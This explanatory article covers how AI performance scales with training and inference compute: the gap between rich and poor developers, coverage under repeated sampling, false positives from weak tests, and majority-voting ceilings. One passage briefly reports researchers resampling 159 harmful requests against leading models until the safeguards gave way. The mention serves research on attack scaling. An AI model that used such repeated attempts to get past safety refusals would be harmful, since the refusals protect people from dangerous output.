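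Renting helps small users more than small developers. A start-up that rents the best model gets very good AI, but it pays the model's owner and has none of the owner's control over the model. The owner can raise the price, restrict access or sell a competing product.

A small organisation can also spend its whole budget on a few valuable problems, as in Ord's example of a person with $10,000 and one question. Epoch AI suggests this might beat the standard product, because a company that serves millions of people uses most of its compute to run models and so tries to use as little as possible for each answer. Customers therefore tend to get a model that uses little of the compute it could, and someone with only a few questions can run the same model with much more compute for each one.

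In November 2025, the AI lab Poetiq used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to outscore Google's own high-inference system, Gemini 3 Deep Think, on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. The system Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30.57 per task, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Deep Think scored 45% and cost more than twice as much, at $77.16. However, ARC Prize (2025), which runs the benchmark, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per task, so Poetiq scored about 16 points higher than Opus 4.5 at about 14 times the cost.

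Large companies can also concentrate their spending, and Ord worries that they might do so on internal projects. A small lab can match a large company's spending on one problem only if the company doesn't consider that problem important.

### When diminishing returns close the gap

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If that is right, each tenfold increase in budget raises intelligence by only the same fixed amount.

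In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described even steeper diminishing returns to training. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of its programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%. A budget of $1 billion would reach only about 80%, and $1 trillion about 90%. The record at the time was higher than these predictions because people had found better ways of using existing models. A small group with a good idea could therefore improve results more than a large one could by adding compute.

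Logarithmic returns alone do not close the gap, though, because two fixed budgets stay the same number of tenfold steps apart. If each tenfold increase in budget adds ten points, and the leader's budget grows 3.6-fold a year while the other stays fixed, the gap widens by about 5.5 points a year. The gain from each tenfold increase shrinks only when performance approaches a ceiling.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* makes this precise for two parties whose compute grows exponentially at different rates. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between them always shrinks to zero in the end. If it has no limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap disappears only when performance grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute, so even logarithmic growth is too fast. The result also applies to two users of the same model whose inference budgets grow at different rates.

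Whether the gap narrows depends on what people value. The paper describes two software engineers. One gives an AI jobs that take a few hours and wants it to get them right. Success can't exceed 100%, so the cheap model eventually does nearly as well as the best. The other engineer wants to hand over the longest job that the AI can finish with an acceptable failure rate. That length has no obvious limit. It doubled about every seven months for leading models, according to figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. After five years at that pace, the leader could manage jobs about 380 times as long as at the start. A cheap model following the same path at 52% of the speed would manage jobs about 22 times as long, and the gap between them would keep growing.

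Even on a single task, the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. A model with 99.9% accuracy scores less than one percentage point above a model with 99% accuracy, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. For an airline or a hospital, that difference could be worth a lot. Under the scaling law above, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, so the party with more compute can stay ahead in reliability long after the accuracy scores look alike.

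Some important abilities have a natural threshold. A chess program on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, and a better program makes no difference to a person who only wants to beat people. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* applies the same reasoning to helping a novice through the steps of making a weapon, where most of the harm comes once a model is good enough. For such abilities, export controls on chips can delay a country but not keep it behind permanently. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window", the years when only a few large companies have an ability and governments can still prepare for everyone to have it. In Murray's article *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, co-author Jayson Lynch draws the commercial lesson that scale is "a short-term strategy".

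### Where the assumptions are weakest

The cheap model catches up only because it benefits from progress across the whole field, and later research by the same group casts doubt on whether all models benefit equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of recent years. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the innovations they tested made training the small models less than 10 times more efficient in total.

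Most of the missing progress seems to come from methods that help more as models get larger. The most important was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It needed about 8 times less compute than the older design to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The total gain was about 3,400-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level implied for 2023 by the trend among notable models, but it might be only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also argues that progress has favoured large scales, but notes that a long shortage of compute might lead researchers to find better methods for small training runs.

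Suppose that algorithms improve only 20-fold in ten years for the $1,000 developer, or 1.35 times a year, while the leader's still improve 2.8 times a year. The gap then peaks after about 4.6 years at twice its former size. After ten years it is 0.30, compared with 0.09 in the table. This example exaggerates the problem, since a $1,000 budget buys far more than 10¹⁶ FLOP and the experiments used tiny models. But leading companies can keep their methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that the gap will still close eventually wherever performance has a ceiling, provided that shared progress doesn't stop altogether. The wait could still be long for a company trying to stay in business.

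Gundlach and colleagues also exempt some kinds of AI from their argument, saying they are uncertain whether their conclusion holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on model-generated data. Their scaling law describes how well a model learns to predict a fixed body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. These other training methods can teach a model things that no human text contains. This is a large exception, because developers use reinforcement learning to produce the reasoning models that benefit most from long inference.

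The other exception is a contest in which a small edge decides the winner. Gundlach and colleagues compare it to a running race, where a slightly faster runner may win nearly every time. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the company with more compute can win it every year, even as its lead shrinks to almost nothing. The advantage may fade in some games as both sides approach perfect play, but markets and lawsuits have no perfect play.

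## Repeated sampling when answers can be checked

Extra inference is most likely to improve results on tasks where a program can check each answer. The user samples answers until one passes, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can still be useful. How much a given budget improves results depends on how often a single attempt succeeds and how much that rate varies between questions.

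Let p be the chance that one attempt at a question is right. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the coverage of that question is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right (p = 1%), ten attempts produce at least one right answer 9.6% of the time, 100 attempts 63% of the time, and 500 attempts 99.3% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one right answer takes about 3/p attempts. At Fable 5.2's output price of 4 cents per 1,000-token answer, that many attempts cost $12 when p = 1% and $120,000 when p = 0.0001%.

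### Coverage over thousands of attempts

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage of a set of problems grows with the number of attempts. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the shape of the curves matters more than the scores. They drew 10,000 answers per problem on two sets of mathematics word problems, a set of competitive programming problems, and a set of theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues in open-source software, they stopped at 250 attempts per issue to save money. A repair counted as successful if it passed the software project's own tests.

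The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same software tools, solved 26.7% for $51. At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts with the DeepSeek model cost $1.80 per issue.

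Repeated sampling did not help every weak model. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, but the Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, still solved none. Coverage formulas do not help a user whose model has practically no chance of writing the right answer.

Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often follows a power law in the number of attempts. With both constants written as positive numbers, the law is:

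log(coverage) ≈ −a × k^(−b)

Fitting a curve of this form to the two SWE-bench Lite results gives a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. The curve predicts 27% at five attempts, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. It predicts 32% at ten attempts, 50% at 100, 65% at 1,000 and 76% at 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds between 12 and 17 points. The figures for 1,000 and 10,000 attempts are extrapolations, and curves of this form fitted some of the other tasks less well, notably the Lean proofs.

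### Why the average follows a power law

This power law is puzzling because the formula for a single question implies much faster progress. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, every further 100 attempts cut the chance of failure to about 37% of what it was, which is an exponential decline. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that both patterns are correct. Failure falls exponentially on each question, but the average over questions falls slowly because a few questions have a very small chance of success per attempt.

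A test with only four questions is enough to see how this happens.

| Attempts per question | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Increasing the number of samples roughly a hundredfold takes each question from unlikely to be solved to almost certain to be solved. The average success rate climbs steadily over a much longer range, because each tenfold increase makes one question almost certain to be solved and begins to raise the chance of solving the next.

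A real test has many questions, so their difficulty can be described by a density f(p), which gives the relative number of questions at each value of p. For small p, the chance that k attempts all fail is close to e^(−kp). Averaging over the questions gives:

average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) × f(p) dp

The factor e^(−kp) is close to 1 when p is far below 1/k and close to 0 when p is far above it. So the questions still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and the average failure rate is roughly the fraction of test questions in that range.

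Now suppose that near p = 0 the density has the form f(p) = C × p^(b−1), where C is a constant. The share of questions with p below 1/k is the area under this curve from 0 to 1/k:

share with p below 1/k = (C/b) × k^(−b)

This is a power law in k. Substituting u = kp to do the integral exactly changes only the constant, from C/b to C × Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function. When failures are rare, −log(coverage) is almost equal to the failure rate, so it follows the same law.

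The simplest case is a test whose questions have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then b = 1, and the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1). After 99 attempts it is still 1%, although a single question with p = 50% would have less than one chance in 10²⁹ of remaining unsolved.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average can arise only if the density has this form near zero. They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had put to leading models in many variations until one got through. On each problem and each request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law on average, and the attackers' success rate against it rose faster than any power law would allow. The attackers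 had got through on every request within their budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests remained to slow the average. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) states the general condition for such cases, which is that the density of questions must shrink extremely fast as p approaches zero.

The exponent b determines how much extra attempts reduce the failure rate. Halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if b = 1 and 32 times as many if b = 0.2. If one user of a model can run ten times as many attempts as another, the second user fails 10^b times as often, or about 1.6 times as often with b = 0.2. That ratio stays the same if both users increase their attempts by the same factor, but the difference in percentage points shrinks towards zero. A perfect check therefore doesn't settle the argument between the two cases, because the answer depends on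 whether the lead is measured by the ratio of failure rates or the difference in scores.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest estimating the density f(p) from a modest number of samples and calculating b from it. On artificial data, this was as accurate as fitting the coverage curve directly, which took 100 to 10,000 times as much inference. A buyer could use this method to find out whether a large sampling budget is worth paying for.

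### What better training does to the curve

So far both users have had the same model. A developer with more training compute also has a better one, and Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a single law to both kinds of spending. The researchers, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. With Q for coverage, C for training compute and k for the number of attempts, the law is:

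log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ (log C × log k)

The last term makes the slope in k equal to β + δ log C. Without it, extra attempts would have the same effect whatever the model's training. Krajewski and colleagues found that the slope becomes steeper as training compute grows. Better training raises the score on the first attempt and also makes every later attempt more useful. They fitted the law to smaller training runs and at most 32 attempts, and it predicted the remaining results with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

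As a hypothetical example, suppose the better-trained model solves 40% of problems on one attempt and has b = 0.4, while a rival's model, trained with less compute, solves 20% and has b = 0.3.

| Attempts by the better-trained model | Attempts the rival needs to match it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 140 | 14 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 65,000 | 65 |

If both models had b = 0.3, the ratio would stay at 6.5, and a rival whose attempts cost a tenth as much could always match the leader without spending more. Because the slopes differ, the rival can do this when the leader makes one attempt per problem, but falls behind well before the leader reaches ten. On this evidence, spending on training and spending on sampling reinforce each other, which favours a developer that can afford plenty of both.

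The steeper slope is not yet firmly established. Brown and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family and found coverage curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways, which would mean a constant ratio. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to one benchmark and to models that had only been pre-trained. They warn that later stages of training can change the pattern, and today's reasoning models undergo a lot of later training.

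*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) suggests why the slope might steepen with training and then stop. In its simple mathematical model, a question can be hard because the system has learned too little or because the question itself is unpredictable. More training data removes the first kind of difficulty, so fewer questions have a tiny p and the slope steepens. Once only the second kind is left, further training can't change the slope. Levi advises spending on training until the slope is near that limit, and on attempts afterwards. If language models behave the same way, a rival could catch up with the leader's slope, though the leader would still do better at any given number of attempts. This remains a hypothesis about language models, because Levi's mathematics covers only a linear system that retrains its last layer.

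A developer that expects its users to sample many times can also train a smaller model on more text. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the best model size, amount of training text and number of attempts under fixed budgets for training and use. The computation needed for an attempt grows in proportion to the model's size, so one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much as 70 attempts by a 1-billion-parameter model. The best choice was therefore a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They trained such models and found that they outperformed the standard ones, although all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple. Anyone who downloads such a model needs less computation for each attempt and does not have to carry out the long training.

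### When wrong answers pass

All these laws assume that the check never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined what happens when it sometimes does. Suppose that on some question a model's attempts are right 10% of the time, and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. A user who keeps drawing until something passes will end up with a right answer two times in three. In general:

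highest possible accuracy = p / (p + q)

where q is the chance that an attempt is wrong and still passes. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't change the mix of right and wrong answers among those that do. If a stronger model is right more than two times in three on its first attempt, the weaker model can't match it at any budget.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming tasks. The original tests for these tasks cover few cases, and other researchers had written much more thorough ones. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests to select answers and the thorough ones to check the selected answers. One selected program was supposed to pick the positive numbers out of a list. It wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

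Weaker models produced more of these false positives than stronger ones. Several produced so many that even unlimited sampling could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models. This also casts some doubt on the HumanEval results of Krajewski and colleagues, because tests with too few cases overstate the accuracy of weak models, and better training may give a larger advantage than their law implies.

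False positives also become more common as the number of attempts rises, even though each attempt is independent. The model solves easy tasks within the first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where an answer that passes is more likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, returning an answer is worthwhile only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Stroebl and colleagues found that, at that ratio, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models whose curves they compared, even if the attempts were free. At higher ratios, it was sometimes best not to try. When wrong answers did little harm, some models benefited from many more attempts.

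Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Users can therefore raise the ceiling by writing better tests, which may be a better use of money than buying more samples. The study used models from 2024 or earlier and tasks that are easy by current standards, but the formula for the ceiling holds for any model and any imperfect check.

Tests can also reject right answers. In the competitive programming set that Brown and colleagues used, 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions. This does less damage than accepting wrong answers, since the user can usually draw more answers until a right one passes, but drawing more answers costs more.

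### When the check is another model

For most work outside mathematics and programming, no test suite or proof checker exists, so developers often use a trained model to score the answers. Early results were poor. On the harder mathematics problems in the study by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. When a scoring model or a vote had to choose the answer, the share of problems answered correctly rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

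Taking more samples can make the chosen answer worse. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) analyse a mathematical model in which a judge gives the highest score to answers closest to its own estimate of the truth. If that estimate is good, the error keeps falling as the number of samples grows, but if it is poor, the error falls at first and then rises, because a larger pool contains more answers that closely match the judge's mistaken estimate. With a perfect judge, once the number of samples is large, taking ten times as many cuts the average squared error about a hundredfold. They also tested small language models on school mathematics questions, with other models judging the answers, and found that results improved up to a certain number of samples and then got worse.

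Hariri and colleagues note that such judges have known biases: they tend to prefer longer answers and can be swayed by the order of the answers. They also note that checking can need its own compute budget. Methods that compare every answer with every other need about 5,000 comparisons for 100 answers and about 500,000 for 1,000, so selection can grow much faster than sampling in the compute it requires.

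How much a scoring model helps also depends on the model that writes the answers. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, Zhang and Li (2027) measured the improvement for 56 combinations of model, training method and subject, with 64 answers per question. They could rank the combinations by improvement quite accurately from four simple statistics, such as how widely the answers varied and how soon the first right one appeared. That last statistic requires questions with known answers. When they fitted an earlier version of their method only to mathematics, it ranked programming tasks the wrong way round, so a company entering a new field would probably need a new set of solved problems.

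### Who has the good checks

Proof checkers and many software test suites are free to use. A student with a laptop can check a Lean proof as reliably as the largest AI company can, although someone must still make sure that the formal statement means what it should. On such tasks the poorer user has a real chance of competing, as the cheap DeepSeek model's results on SWE-bench Lite showed. The richer user can still buy more attempts, and these continue to improve results for longer than they would without a reliable check. Both cases therefore have some support, and the outcome depends on whether the task includes many very hard questions that can be solved with more attempts.

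In law, medicine or scientific research, a reliable check may require paid experts, laboratory experiments or years of records. None of these studies gives the cost of such a check, so the size of this barrier is unknown. Users pay for every sample, but a developer can build a verifier once and use it on millions of answers. A large company can spread the cost of building it over more customers than a small one can, which restores some of the economies of scale that Ord expected inference spending to weaken. It can also keep the verifier to itself. Because developers use verifiers to choose the examples on which they train reasoning models, one good verifier can improve both the model and the selection of its answers.

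The best verifier for a given job may still belong to someone outside the AI industry. An engineering firm with twenty years of its own test results might be better able to check new designs than any AI developer, and it could rent a model to generate them.

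## Majority voting and where it stops helping

When nothing can check the answers, a program can use majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and ignores the reasoning behind it. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, with one chain of thought and 74.4% with a vote over 40. The method requires no extra training or judge, but it works only when a program can compare the answers. It doesn't help with essays, for example, because 40 essays on the same subject will all be different.

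### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. Three votes give the right answer if at least two of them are right:

accuracy with three votes = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting makes the answer the model gives most often more likely to be selected, whether or not it is correct. If each vote has a probability p = 0.6 of being correct, accuracy rises to 0.648 with three votes, 0.683 with five and about 0.98 with 101. With p = 0.4, it falls to 0.352 with three votes, 0.317 with five and about 0.02 with 101.

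Two extra votes can change the result only if the earlier ones were split as evenly as an odd number allows. Going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 therefore changes accuracy by:

change = C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [p(1 − p)]^(n+1) × (2p − 1)

Here C(2n + 1, n + 1) is the number of ways to pick n + 1 votes out of 2n + 1. The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The middle factor shrinks fastest when p is far from one half, so the vote settles quickly on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and slowly on questions where p is close to one half.

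When there are more than two possible answers, the right one only needs more votes than any single wrong answer, as when 23 won the earlier remainder problem with four votes out of ten. Voting will still pick the right answer for a model that is right 30% of the time if its errors are scattered over many answers.

### A test with three kinds of question

Real tests include some questions where voting helps and others where it hurts. In a hypothetical test, the model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples on most questions, and no single wrong answer comes up often. On other questions, one wrong answer comes up more often than the right one, and on a few, the model never gives the right answer.

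| Share of the test | Chance that a sample is right | Chance of the most common wrong answer | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of an unlimited vote | Coverage with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | Very small | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | Any | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whole test | | | 27% | 60% | 90% |

Voting raises the score from 27% to 60%, but more votes cannot raise it further. A perfect verifier would raise it to 90%.

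Vote accuracy also reaches its limit early. If no two of the less common wrong answers match and the program breaks ties at random, three samples give a vote accuracy of 33% and coverage of 55%. Ten samples raise these to 60% and 79%. With thirty samples, coverage rises to 89% but vote accuracy is still 60%.

### Two ceilings

As the number of samples grows, majority voting settles on the model's most common answer to each question, so accuracy approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

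One experiment measured where majority voting stops helping, using 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. About 27% of single answers were right. Voting raised accuracy to 45% with about 64 samples, and more samples hardly changed it. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples, reached 88%. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so over half of the vote's successes came from problems where most answers were wrong but the wrong answers differed from each other.

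Stronger models have the same problem, but with a smaller gap between the voting score and the share of problems with at least one right answer. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 answers to each of 120 competition problems from 20 model configurations. The best configuration scored 75.56% with one answer and 78.33% with a vote over 80, although at least one answer was right on 91.67% of the problems.

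Bay and Yearick also describe a correlation ceiling, which limits how much repeated samples reveal about a model's average accuracy. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together because some questions are harder than others. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts, n attempts are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number of samples = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective number of independent attempts cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes, where n is the number of attempts at one question and ρ is the correlation between them. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for interviews with several members of one household. In Brown and colleagues' mathematics data on repeated sampling, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating average accuracy, 10,000 attempts at one question were therefore worth only about two independent attempts, so someone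 testing a model should spend the money on more questions.

A vote on a single question goes wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, and each new sample is drawn from the same distribution. The second ceiling does not explain this failure, since independent samples from the same model are almost uncorrelated once the question is fixed. Bay and Yearick estimated a correlation of 0.0007 from five separate runs. Correlation matters in a vote between different models that make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement by Kohli in which nine models acting as judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

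### Why more votes can lower the score

The accuracy of a majority vote can rise and then fall as more samples are added. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found this in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* when they asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions many times. On one fact-checking question, the model chose the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so more calls made the vote more likely to be wrong. On another, it was right 67% of the time, so more calls helped. These results contradict *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a later work that lists steady improvement with more samples as a property of self-consistency.

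A mixture of easy and hard questions makes accuracy rise and then fall as votes are added, because the majority settles on the right answer to easy questions faster than it settles on the wrong answer to hard ones. In this example, each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 85% of the time on the 60% of questions it finds easy and 40% of the time on the rest.

| Votes | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Average |
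|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71.1% |
| 7 | 99% | 29% | 70.9% |
| 21 | 100% | 17% | 67.0% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 60.8% |

Nearly all the gains on the easy questions come from the first few votes. On the hard questions, the chance of a correct answer is closer to 50%, so accuracy keeps falling for much longer as votes are added. The average score with 21 votes is the same as with a single answer, and with 101 votes it is lower.

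For a mixture of this kind, Chen and colleagues give the best number of votes. With a share α of easy questions, a success rate p₁ on those and p₂ on the hard ones, it is:

best number = 2 × log{[α/(1 − α)] × [(2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)]} / log{[p₂(1 − p₂)]/[p₁(1 − p₁)]}

The example gives 5.2, which agrees with the peak at five votes in the table.

*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) extends this from two levels of difficulty to any mixture of questions with two possible answers. Liu pairs each success rate with the rate equally far on the other side of 50%, such as 70% with 30%. If equal numbers of questions have success rates of 70% and 30%, voting leaves their average accuracy unchanged, because it gains on the first group exactly what it loses on the second. The effect of voting on average accuracy therefore depends only on how many more questions each pair has at one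 rate than at the other.

Extra votes never lower average accuracy if, at every distance from one half, at least as many questions have a chance of a right answer above one half as below it, and they never raise it if at least as many fall below as above at every distance. If more questions fall above one half at some distances and more fall below at others, the accuracy curve can change direction, because the effect of extra votes depends increasingly on the questions closest to one half. Liu constructs a mixture of questions whose curve changes direction infinitely often, although its rises and falls total at most 50 percentage points.

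This makes extrapolation risky. Liu proves that ten attempts per question are enough to calculate the accuracy of any vote of up to ten, but in general not of larger votes, however many questions the test contains. Chen and colleagues predicted the results of much larger votes from small ones, but only by assuming a particular formula for how accuracy on each question changes with the size of the vote.

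Voting can also change results on individual questions a lot while barely moving the average. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting raised Qwen's average score from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Gains were rarer but reached 70 percentage points on a single question. Both models were weak on this test, where random guessing scores 25%, so voting should hurt a stronger model on fewer questions.

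Ideally, a user would apply majority voting only to the questions where it helps. Bahuguna tried to identify those questions by how strongly a few sampled answers agreed, but this did no better than voting on every question. Even among the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%.

### Forecasting the gain from two calls

A company may want to know whether voting is worth paying for before it buys thousands of samples. For two-way decisions, Liu shows in a second paper, *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026), that asking each question twice is often enough to tell. The company needs a set of questions with known answers. It records μ, the share of single calls that are right, and ν, the share of questions on which both calls are right. The accuracy of a three-way vote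 must then lie between:

lowest = ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ)

highest = 3ν − 2ν²/μ

Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and each answers every question twice. The first gets both answers right on 54% of questions, exactly one right on 32% and neither on 14%. Taking a majority vote over three answers is certain to help this model, because its accuracy would be between 71.1% and 78.7%. The second model is more consistent, with both answers right on 66% of questions, one on 8% and neither on 26%. Voting could help or hurt it, because its three-vote accuracy could be between 67.1% and 73.5%. When a model is right more than half the time, three votes are guaranteed to help if it gets exactly one of two answers right more than twice as often as it gets neither right.

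Liu tested this on two standard sets of yes-or-no language questions. In two settings with high randomness, two calls guaranteed gains of at least 0.70 and 0.72 points with 95% confidence, and adding a third call produced gains of 3.22 and 4.65 points. For Qwen2.5-7B at low randomness, the two calls disagreed on only about 0.6% of questions, which ruled out a gain of even half a point from three or five votes.

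The test can also change which model a buyer should choose. On one question set, Phi-4-mini was 0.86 points behind Llama 3.1-8B with one call but 1.04 points ahead after five votes, because Phi was running with much more randomness and its errors varied more from call to call. These forecasts all cover small votes on questions with two possible answers. Two calls are much less useful for predicting the limit of a very large vote, which depends on exactly how many questions the model answers correctly more than half the time. Gains have also proved difficult to predict for more complex answers. The statistics that Zhang and Li used to rank models by how much they gain from a scoring model were almost useless for ranking them by how much they gain from voting.

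### Lessons from a mathematics competition

The third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition, AIMO 3, limited inference to five hours on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, for 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes 42 entries, most of which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with eight attempts per problem. A vote among the attempts decided each answer, with extra weight for those in which the model seemed confident. Over 21 runs, this system solved 39.3 problems on average, with scores ranging from 34 to 42.

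Nitarach told different attempts to use different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards from the answer, hoping that they would make less similar mistakes and so improve the vote. Mixed strategies scored between 38 and 40, well within the variation of the original system. An instruction to begin by writing code scored 41 on its first run, but only 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it.

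Changing the model made a much larger difference. With the same eight attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average, about eight fewer than the larger model. With 32 attempts, its score fell to 26 in a single run. All the attempts shared the same five hours, so each had less time. The drop therefore shows that extra votes can lower the score when the time budget is fixed, but not that they are harmful in themselves.

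The better model also did not need much more computation to run. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5.1 billion of them for each token, compared with 3.6 billion for gpt-oss-20b. Computation per token is usually estimated in proportion to the parameters used, so the larger model needs about 1.4 times as much. Most of the extra resources it required were for training and for the memory needed to hold it.

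Nitarach says mixed strategies failed because random sampling had already made the errors as independent as possible, and reports negative correlations in all 19 cases calculated. Those correlations are not evidence for this explanation, because the formula used gives −1/(N − 1) for any N attempts that include both right and wrong answers. The competition scores are better evidence, though most of the variants were run only once.

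Voting missed some correct answers that the model had produced. The organisers found that with 20 attempts per problem, gpt-oss-120b produced at least one right answer to about 45.5 of the 50 problems, roughly six more than the average voting run solved. With 100 attempts, it covered about 49. Part of the six-problem gap arises because the voting runs used only eight attempts. A better way of choosing answers could have closed the rest.

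### Raising the ceiling

Weighting votes can raise the ceiling, usually according to how much probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. With unlimited samples, each answer's total is proportional to the share of samples that gave it multiplied by their average weight. In the invented test above, a right answer drawn 10% of the time would beat a wrong one drawn 40% of the time only if its samples had, on average, more than four times the weight of the wrong answer's samples.

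Measures of confidence seldom separate right answers from wrong ones so clearly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared seven ways of weighting votes by confidence with a plain vote, using eight models, five sets of questions and eight samples per question. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and question set was better than the plain vote after correcting for the number of comparisons. The weighted votes chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, so they could rarely improve on it.

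Choosing an answer by the model's confidence alone can be less accurate than taking a single sample. When Hariri and colleagues picked the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, accuracy for their best model fell from 75.56% with one sample to 65.83% with 80. With more samples, there were more chances for a confident but wrong answer to be picked.

*Best-of-Majority* (2025) combines counting with a reward model, which scores answers. It discards answers that appear too rarely, then uses the reward model to rank the rest. In the invented test, this would remove the scattered wrong answers and leave the reward model to choose between the common wrong answer and the right one. If the model chose correctly 80% of the time on those questions, accuracy would rise from 60% to 84%.

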